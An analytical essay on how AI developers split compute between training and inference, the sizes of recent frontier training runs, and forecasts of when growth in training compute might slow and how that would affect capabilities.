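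Forecasters expect inference to eventually use more compute than training across the industry, but they disagree about when. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will take more than half of AI compute by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* (2026) puts the change three years later, and forecasts 46 gigawatts for inference and 36 for training in 2035. Within training, it forecasts 21 gigawatts for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, and nearly 13 for training new general-purpose models. The latter is only about a sixth of the capacity for training and inference combined, but it is far more than any training run has used so far, so the forecast leaves plenty of room for larger runs.

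### Why training and inference tend to grow together

A better-trained model can often reach a given quality with less inference, and a weaker model can sometimes catch up by working longer on each question. EPRI describes a theoretical analysis by Ege Erdil, who concluded from this trade-off that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference. A simple version of the argument assumes that

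performance = a × ln(training compute) + b × ln(inference compute)

where a and b measure how much each kind of compute helps. If the total is fixed, the best split is the one at which moving a little more compute in either direction brings no gain. That happens when

a / training compute = b / inference compute

so training's best share of the total is a/(a + b). If both kinds help equally, each should get half.

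A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could cut its total from 101 units to 20 if ten times as much training let its model perform as well with a tenth of the inference compute. It would then use 10 units for each. Heavier use of a model therefore makes extra training more valuable, because the training saves compute on every question users ask.

The case for an exactly even split is weak, though. When a equals b, a developer that gives training only 25 per cent of its compute needs about 15 per cent more in total to match the even split's performance, and one that gives training 10 per cent needs 67 per cent more. The argument makes an extreme shift towards inference look wasteful, but it gives little reason to rule out a moderate one. EPRI likewise treats it as a reason not to expect a major shift soon.

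The formula for this trade-off also applies only where training compute and inference compute can replace each other. Extra inference compute cannot supply a fact that a small model did not learn in training, and some tasks are so easy that better training saves almost no inference compute.

Business customers usually pay per token, so they cover the cost of long answers, while the developer pays for training in advance. A company short of cash may therefore prefer to sell more inference rather than train a model that needs less of it. Competition limits this, since a rival with a more efficient model could charge less.

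When chips are scarce, serving customers may earn a developer more in the short term than training a new model. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A training run that occupies the equivalent of 230,000 H100s for 100 days would use about $1.1 billion of compute at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about twice its inference spending, so at that ratio the same chips could have brought in $2.2 billion from customers. That is more than a fifth of what OpenAI earned in the third quarter of 2026. A developer would give up that revenue only if it expected the new model to earn more later.

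Even if the argument holds, a developer could keep half its compute in R&D for years while its largest training run used a shrinking share of that half. This is possible because the formula counts all spending on better models, including experiments, as training.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer training a new flagship model with a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this was possible. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Then they found ways to make reinforcement learning far more effective, and tripling the compute for this small later stage became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining.

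Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Under the old methods, a model might need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, a model could perform equally well with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

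OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model so much reinforcement learning that its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's, but either would have taken longer. A large model is slow and expensive to run through practice tasks, developers have to test the methods again at each new size, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at programming and because people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

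OpenAI also lacked the spare chips to scale up GPT-5 as much as its name suggested. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 above 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He said using about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for inference and experiments.

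You's figure of 200,000 may be too low. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s. Epoch AI now estimates that all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024, many of them older types, had the computing power of about 386,000 H100s.

Although GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

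### How reinforcement learning changes what counts as training

Much of the work in RL is inference, because the model has to generate its attempts before a program can check them. This inference counts as training compute because its results are used to adjust the model. A cluster can therefore spend most of its time on inference while training a model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining but at most 20 per cent in RL. If a cluster reaches 25 per cent in pretraining and 10 per cent in RL, moving it to RL cuts the operations it performs each day by 60 per cent. Growth in training compute could therefore slow even if every chip remained assigned to training.

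What counts as a single training run is also less clear than it was. A developer can train a large model, use it to write practice problems or sample answers, and then train a smaller model on them. Epoch AI points out that the smaller model's training compute could reasonably include the compute used to train the larger one. If developers increasingly work this way, the usual count, which excludes it, will understate the compute needed to produce their best models.

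Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) could hold down total training compute only while RL was a small part of the run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would go from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. The first tenfold increase, from 1 to 10 per cent, adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to run out of RL increases that add little to total compute within little more than a year, and then to return to larger runs.

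Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, doubts that AI developers will find larger reinforcement learning (RL) runs worthwhile. In 2025 he estimated from published charts that early reasoning models needed about 100 times as much RL to match the benefit of thinking ten times as long. He also pointed out that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining the model can learn from every word, whereas in RL it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

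Ord's comparison implies that a is half of b in the formula above, so the best share for training would be a third instead of a half. That is a moderate shift, but growth would slow more if each new increase in RL cost billions of dollars and brought only a small gain. His evidence comes from a few charts of early models, and better practice tasks could improve the returns. EPRI notes OpenAI's finding that reasoning performance "consistently improves" with more RL, which is compatible with Ord's argument about how much compute each improvement takes. RL and thinking time also depend on each other, because a model has to learn to use long reasoning before extra thinking time helps much.

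### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's share of chips

Evidence from 2026 supports Epoch AI's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6. In March 2026, Altman said OpenAI was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its first site in Abilene, according to *GPT 6*, a commentator's compilation. The commentator assumes he meant GPT-6. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said its training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the GPUs were Blackwell chips.

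Brockman's number allows a rough check on Astra's training compute. By EPRI's figures, Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 B200s equal about 230,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, they would perform 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is close to the New York Times estimate of just under 10²⁷ and about four times GPT-4.5's compute. The length of the run is an assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pretraining and RL but does not say how much compute each took.

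The same number suggests that OpenAI gave Astra a much smaller part of its chips than it had given GPT-4.5.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Likely time of training | May to September 2024 | first half of 2026 |
| Chips used, in H100 equivalents | 40,000–100,000 | about 230,000 |
| All OpenAI's chips, in H100 equivalents | about 200,000 | 1.7 to 2.5 million |
| Share used for the run | 20–50% | 9–13% |

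The totals come from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of each year. The figure for GPT-4.5 is midway between two of them on a logarithmic scale, and the upper figure for Astra assumes that OpenAI's compute kept growing 4x a year into the spring.

On these estimates, the share fell from about a third to about a tenth. If OpenAI had used a third of its chips for Astra, the run would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level of the 4.2x trend line in September 2026. Repurposing could therefore explain all of Astra's apparent shortfall, which makes it the best-supported of the four routes so far, at least for OpenAI.

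The calculation is uncertain because "more than 100,000" is a minimum and OpenAI may have generated RL attempts on other chips that Brockman did not count. The company may also have wanted a larger run but lacked enough chips at one site. An overall shortage of chips is not a good explanation, because OpenAI's total compute grew about 12-fold between the two runs (from 200,000 to as much as 2.5 million H100 equivalents).

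Some compute also moved towards new models in 2026. In April OpenAI said that although it loved Sora, its video generator, it needed to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies" (*GPT 6*). OpenAI was taking resources from one of its products, but "automated researchers" need inference and experiments as well as large training runs.

### Whether developers still need giant clusters

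Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that the largest clusters no longer have the purpose companies designed them for. Glenn Lockwood helped support a very large training run at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data-storage company. He calls his account partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly "editorialization".

Lockwood's main example is GPT-4.5. Microsoft spent billions of dollars on a new cluster for it, and OpenAI shut the model down five months after its release. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. If the profit margins were equal and GPT-4o fitted on one eight-chip server, as Lockwood assumes, one copy of GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 chips. OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed users more than GPT-4.5 did, and Lockwood infers from its release date that OpenAI probably trained it on an older, smaller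 cluster.

Very large runs are also unpleasant to manage. They often use the first chips off the production line, which fail in ways nobody has seen before, so specialists have to watch the machines day and night. Weeks into a run, the model can still go wrong beyond repair. Lockwood says developers now prefer to finish in hours or days. They can spread training over more chips with little loss of efficiency, so a job that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000. The total compute is the same, but a failure wastes days instead of weeks.

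His evidence for this change is data from "a couple dozen" training runs, and he doesn't say whose they were. They could be fine-tuning, experiments or the work of smaller developers. They are unlikely to include many frontier runs, because even 100,000 H100s working for three days at 40 per cent utilisation perform only about 10²⁵ FLOP, half the amount used to train GPT-4 in 2022. So although his data may well show how most clusters are used, we can't infer from them how the leading developers use their largest ones.

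Companies are still building enormous training clusters. Microsoft's Fairwater design connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network for training, and Amazon built its Rainier cluster, with almost half a million Trainium 2 chips, to train Anthropic's future models. Lockwood attributes this mainly to sunk costs. Microsoft bought its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, when GPT-4 had just made scaling look certain to work, and companies rarely abandon a project that far along.

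Later events are evidence against his argument. Astra, which came out a few months after his essay, was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Huang said there were already plans to bring 400,000 online. A 100-day training run on that many Blackwell chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have computing capacity equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as much as Colossus 2.

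But a company can build a large site without planning a large training run. The same buildings and chips can run inference for customers just as well, and EPRI notes that inference does not need one big networked cluster. The network is a better indication of what the company intends than the size of the site, because connecting hundreds of thousands of chips closely enough for a single run is expensive and there would be little reason to do it for inference alone.

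xAI has already repurposed Colossus 1, the cluster where it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent the whole cluster to Anthropic. The cluster has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

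The deal leaves xAI with less compute for its own next model, although xAI has been expanding Colossus 2. Across the industry, the deal could either slow or speed up the growth of training compute. Anthropic needed more compute because demand for its models had surged, and it may use the cluster mainly to serve customers. But Anthropic was also training some of the strongest models, and the added chips could free its other chips for a larger training run.

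### How far the largest run could grow again

A developer that has cut the share of its largest run can raise it again, and this can make training compute grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity in 2025. Suppose that the compute of such runs grows 4.5x a year, that runs stop getting longer and that world capacity grows 2.3x a year. The share then rises by 4.5 / 2.3 ≈ 1.96x a year, and the time it takes to reach a share s is

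years = ln(s / 2.5%) / ln 1.96

This gives 3.4 years to reach a quarter of the world's capacity and 5.5 years to reach all of it. These times depend heavily on how fast capacity grows. The 2.3x figure is for Nvidia chips, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* counts the chips of all major designers and finds growth of 3.3x a year since 2022.

| Growth of world capacity | Basis | Years to a quarter | Years to all of it |
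|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x a year | Nvidia chips in operation | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.5x a year | computing power of new chips sold, since 2024 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 3.0x a year | all AI chips, 2025 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 3.3x a year | all AI chips, since 2022 | 7.4 | 11.9 |

If chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate, so the last two rows are probably too optimistic.

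A single company reaches its limit much sooner. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If it kept a 12.5 per cent share and ran a training job that initially used 2.5 per cent of the world's compute, the job would need half of OpenAI's chips after 1.4 years and all of them after 2.4 years, at the growth rates in the table's first row. The earlier estimate of more than four years assumed that runs would keep getting longer. OpenAI could delay reaching the limit by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent, grow a third faster than the rest of the industry, and have about 80 per cent within five years.

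The share seems to have fallen instead in 2026. Astra's 230,000 H100 equivalents were about 1.4 per cent of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that companies were building data centres faster than they were enlarging their training runs, so training compute could "come back with a vengeance".

If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, as third-party forecasts of its power capacity suggest, it will end the year with about 7 million H100 equivalents. A third of them, the share it gave GPT-4.5, would perform 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A model released in mid-2027 would need about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to be on the 4.2x trend, so a single run of this size could bring OpenAI almost back to it.

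That run would cost about $11 billion at $2 per chip-hour, compared with the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. It would also need more chips than Colossus 2 contains, so OpenAI would probably have to spread it over several sites. During the run, customers and researchers would have a third fewer chips to use.

Once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's spare capacity, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry installs chips. Epoch AI estimates that keeping growth at 4x a year would then require AI capex to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. It would have to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion in 2029.

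## Forecasts of a slowdown: their record, its likely size and its effect on capabilities

Since 2018, when OpenAI published an influential estimate of how fast training compute was growing, forecasters have predicted that the growth would slow. Enough time has passed to check the early predictions, which helps in judging the current ones.

### Earlier predictions

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of about 11.5x a year, and a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would soon be unaffordable.

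*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimated the cost of the trend in AI training compute, using the prices Google charged to rent its AI chips. The paper was written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Date | Cost of the largest run if the trend continued | What costs about as much |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
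| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP by May 2027. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might already have broken.

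They were right about that trend. Continuing it would have required a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2021, and one of about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. That is about 900 times the compute Grok 4 used. The 2025 run would have occupied 130 million H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, but the world had the equivalent of only about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025.

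However, OpenAI's trend was a poor starting point for a forecast. OpenAI had fitted it to only 15 systems, and the largest of them, AlphaGo Zero, was an outlier. Sevilla and colleagues later found a doubling time of about six months and concluded that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the speed of growth by roughly a factor of two. By 2020 the largest runs were already falling below the trend. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend. Much of the slowdown that Lohn and Musser predicted had therefore happened before they published.

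Training compute then continued to grow at 4x to 5x a year. Lohn and Musser expected researchers to turn from "brute-force" methods to work on specific applications, but the compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. They have been more accurate about spending. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. Grok 4's training run would have cost about $2.6 billion at the prices they used, and about $700 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

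In 2024 a forum user gave a 33 per cent chance that growth in the number of chips used for the largest training runs would slow sharply straight after GPT-5, because of a shortage of power. The user assumed that GPT-5 would need 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts, and that the next model would need ten times as much of both. If the site for that next model took four years to build, the number of chips would grow only 1.8x a year. Readers objected that developers could spread a run over several sites, and the user accepted that the claim was probably wrong.

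The number of chips used for training may have stopped growing quickly. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s for Grok 4, and OpenAI used "more than 100,000" Blackwell chips for GPT-6 Astra a year later, although both figures are minimums. A lack of power at single sites does not convincingly explain this. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, or grew about 3.3x a year, and OpenAI had far more chips than it used for Astra. GPT-5 was also smaller than the forum author had assumed.

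It is too early to check Epoch AI's 2022 projection. Its simulations assumed that compute would double every six months until some point between 2030 and 2040, and then grow only as fast as Moore's law.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts put the start of a slowdown anywhere from 2026 to the 2030s.

| Forecast | When growth slows | Main cause | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
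| Epoch AI, dashboard (2026) | not before 2030 | none | trends "appear set to continue" |
| Epoch AI, lead times (2025) | 2026 or 2027 | longer waits between investment and returns | confident of the direction, unsure of the size |
| Epoch AI, run length | around 2027 | runs reach their longest useful length | 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029 for reaching the limit |
| Nesov (2025) | after about 2028 | spending stops rising | possible, but not what he expects |
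| EPRI, with Epoch AI (2025) | by the 2030s | cost and power | almost certain |

Epoch AI appears on both sides because it extends past trends in its dashboard but, in its essays, looks for reasons why those trends might end. The dashboard's outlook is harder to believe given its own estimate that training costs grow 3.5x a year, well above the older estimate of 2.4x. If Grok 4 cost $700 million, a run in mid-2030 would cost about $370 billion at that rate (0.7 × 3.5⁵), or half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. At 2.4x a year, it would cost about $56 billion.

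Nesov forecasts that growth will slow if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2028. He has said that he does not particularly expect this but can't confidently rule it out. After discussing the forecast with readers, he now thinks that investment might grow 1.1x a year on average instead of staying flat. Compute would then grow about 1.55x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050. He expects the path to be uneven, with a painful crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

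EPRI's forecast is the safest, but it gives the least guidance about the next few years. In its coverage of the EPRI paper, Latitude Media notes that efficiency improvements could also slow scaling.

Plans for data centres allow a more precise forecast for the next two years. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's updates, reports that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI then expects a return to trend, as a site in Cedar Rapids reaches the equivalent of 3.5 million H100s and Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million. If Meta used all of Hyperion for one 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas growth of 4.2x a year from GPT-4 would reach 3.7 × 10²⁸ by mid-2028. Keeping up with that growth would require a longer run, faster 8-bit arithmetic or several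 sites working together.

None of the forecasts in the table gives a probability that growth will slow by a particular year. The closest is the forum author's 33 per cent, but it concerned the number of chips and a single model generation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give probabilities for some of the causes. They consider whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. For that to happen, they argue, industry would have to expand the production of chips and power massively, to which they give 46 per cent. They then estimate the chance of avoiding each of several events that could derail progress:

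| Event | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| War, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| Delay caused or advised by AI itself | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 38 per cent chance of avoiding all five events. This does not imply a 62 per cent chance of a compute slowdown, because the estimates apply to a world that has already invented very capable AI, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to be more likely than they are now. The estimates also cover the period to 2043. An event could delay such AI without interrupting growth in the largest training runs, or slow that growth for a few years without delaying such AI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result.

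### Four scenarios to 2030

The following scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. All start from a largest run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, close to the unconfirmed figure for GPT-6 Astra. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run after t years is

largest run = 10²⁷ × g^t

In the setback scenario, developers make the largest run of 2027 a tenth of its planned size, then resume growth of 4.2x a year. The last column gives the year the largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

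| Scenario | Calculation for 2030 | End of 2028, FLOP | End of 2030, FLOP | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of 4.2x a year | 10²⁷ × 4.2⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 2030 |
| Lead times slow growth to 2.5x | 10²⁷ × 2.5⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 2032 |
| Flat spending, growth of 1.4x | 10²⁷ × 1.4⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2042 |
| Tenfold setback in 2027, then 4.2x | 10²⁷ × 4.2⁴ / 10 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 2032 |

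The 2.5x rate is the growth rate of OpenAI's total compute under Epoch AI's lead-time rule if each extra year of waiting is counted once. Applying it to the largest run assumes that the run's share of total compute stays constant. If the delays instead accumulated from 2027, the largest run of 2030 would be slightly smaller, at about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A tenfold setback would at first reduce the largest training run by far the most, making the largest run of 2027 smaller than Astra's. But after about two years, the largest run would be bigger than under flat spending, and by mid-2031 it would also be bigger than in the lead-time scenario. Under flat spending, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be 81 times below the trend, equivalent to a delay of about three years, and the gap would still be widening.

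The timing of a slowdown also matters a lot. If growth stayed at 4.2x until the end of 2028 and spending then stopped rising, as Nesov considers possible, the largest run of 2030 would use about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly the same as in the lead-time and setback scenarios. But the largest run would not reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP until 2036.

Chip supply alone would probably not prevent the trend scenario, since Epoch AI's central estimate was that it would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The starting point is less certain than it appears in the table. If the largest run at the end of 2026 were 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every figure in the two FLOP columns would be three times as high.

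### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI capabilities from a projection of compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

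Their model has two equations. The first makes time horizon depend on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is an unknown function. The second describes how training methods improve:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, but every gain makes the next one harder to find. If E grows steadily, A eventually settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of E. Combining the equations gives

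growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Growth rates here are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ, the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent, is about 0.45. Time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model requires a constant γ. So if training and experiments each keep the same share of research compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

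In this model, a slowdown therefore reduces progress both because developers have less compute for the final training run and because they discover better methods more slowly when they can run fewer experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same methods, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

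The projection bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those forecasts, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The projection assumes that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards and that computing power per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
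|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. The row with diminishing returns uses a curve that fits the levelling off among the largest models. If returns diminish in this way, the other rows understate the delays.

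OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had both grown about 3.3x a year. For the scenarios above, the model therefore implies that time horizon would double about every nine months, instead of every seven, if all research compute grew 2.5x a year. If compute grew 1.4x a year, each doubling would take about two years.

The weakest assumption is that compute alone determines how fast methods improve. Two quantities can rise steadily over the same seven years without one causing the other, and OpenAI's staff was also growing, by about 1.6x a year. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version that includes researchers. If staff numbers kept growing while compute growth halved, growth in time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small, but this version assumes that all researchers are people a company has to hire. AI systems that could do the research themselves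 would change the result much more.

### Whether better methods could make up the difference

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes the opposite view. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI methods faster and faster without additional hardware. The need for large experiments is one of the strongest objections to this idea, but Forethought concludes there is a good chance it would not hold progress back. Forethought describes the paper as a rough research note in which it has limited confidence. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no such explosion occurs, and say their forecasts apply only until one begins.

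Whitfill and colleagues' data imply that efficiency improved about 3.5x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2x to 37x. If training and experimental compute both grow 4.2x a year, effective compute grows 4.2 × 3.5 = 14.7x a year, and λ/β is ln 3.5 / ln 4.2 ≈ 0.87.

| Growth in compute | Efficiency gain needed to keep effective compute on trend | Efficiency gain in Whitfill and colleagues' model |
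|---|---|---|
| 4.2x a year | 3.5x | 3.5x |
| 2.5x a year | 5.9x | 2.2x |
| 1.4x a year | 10.5x | 1.3x |

If spending stayed flat, researchers would have to improve methods three times as much each year as before, while adding far fewer experiments than they used to. In the model, they would manage only 1.3x.

Evidence from 2026 seems at first to favour the optimistic view. The compute used in OpenAI's largest training run appears to have grown only about 2.8x a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, yet Epoch AI's capability index still rose 14 points a year, so better methods seem to have made up for slow growth in the final run. Grok 4 also fits this view. It was not clearly better than smaller rivals, and Transformer reports that some observers blame a lack of the algorithmic improvements that other developers had made.

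But growth in total compute did not slow in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Because chips were also getting cheaper, both companies probably had at least four times as much computing power as a year before, and they could use much of it for experiments.

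Whitfill and colleagues' model can explain this pattern. If training compute grows 2.8x a year while experimental compute grows 4.2x, growth in time horizon falls by only about 15 per cent. A developer would therefore lose little progress by moving compute from its largest run to experiments, but a great deal by no longer buying chips. This means we can't infer from the events of 2026 how well better methods could replace compute if total compute stopped growing quickly.

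Evidence from past innovations is also inconclusive. Barnett's estimates suggest that many ideas could still be developed during a shortage of compute, but the few with the largest effects might not be.

Automated researchers also need chips for inference. If AI systems could choose experiments much better than people, they might get more progress from each chip, and the model's estimates would be too pessimistic. If they mainly proposed more experiments, they would compete for the same clusters, and a slowdown in total compute would hold them back too.
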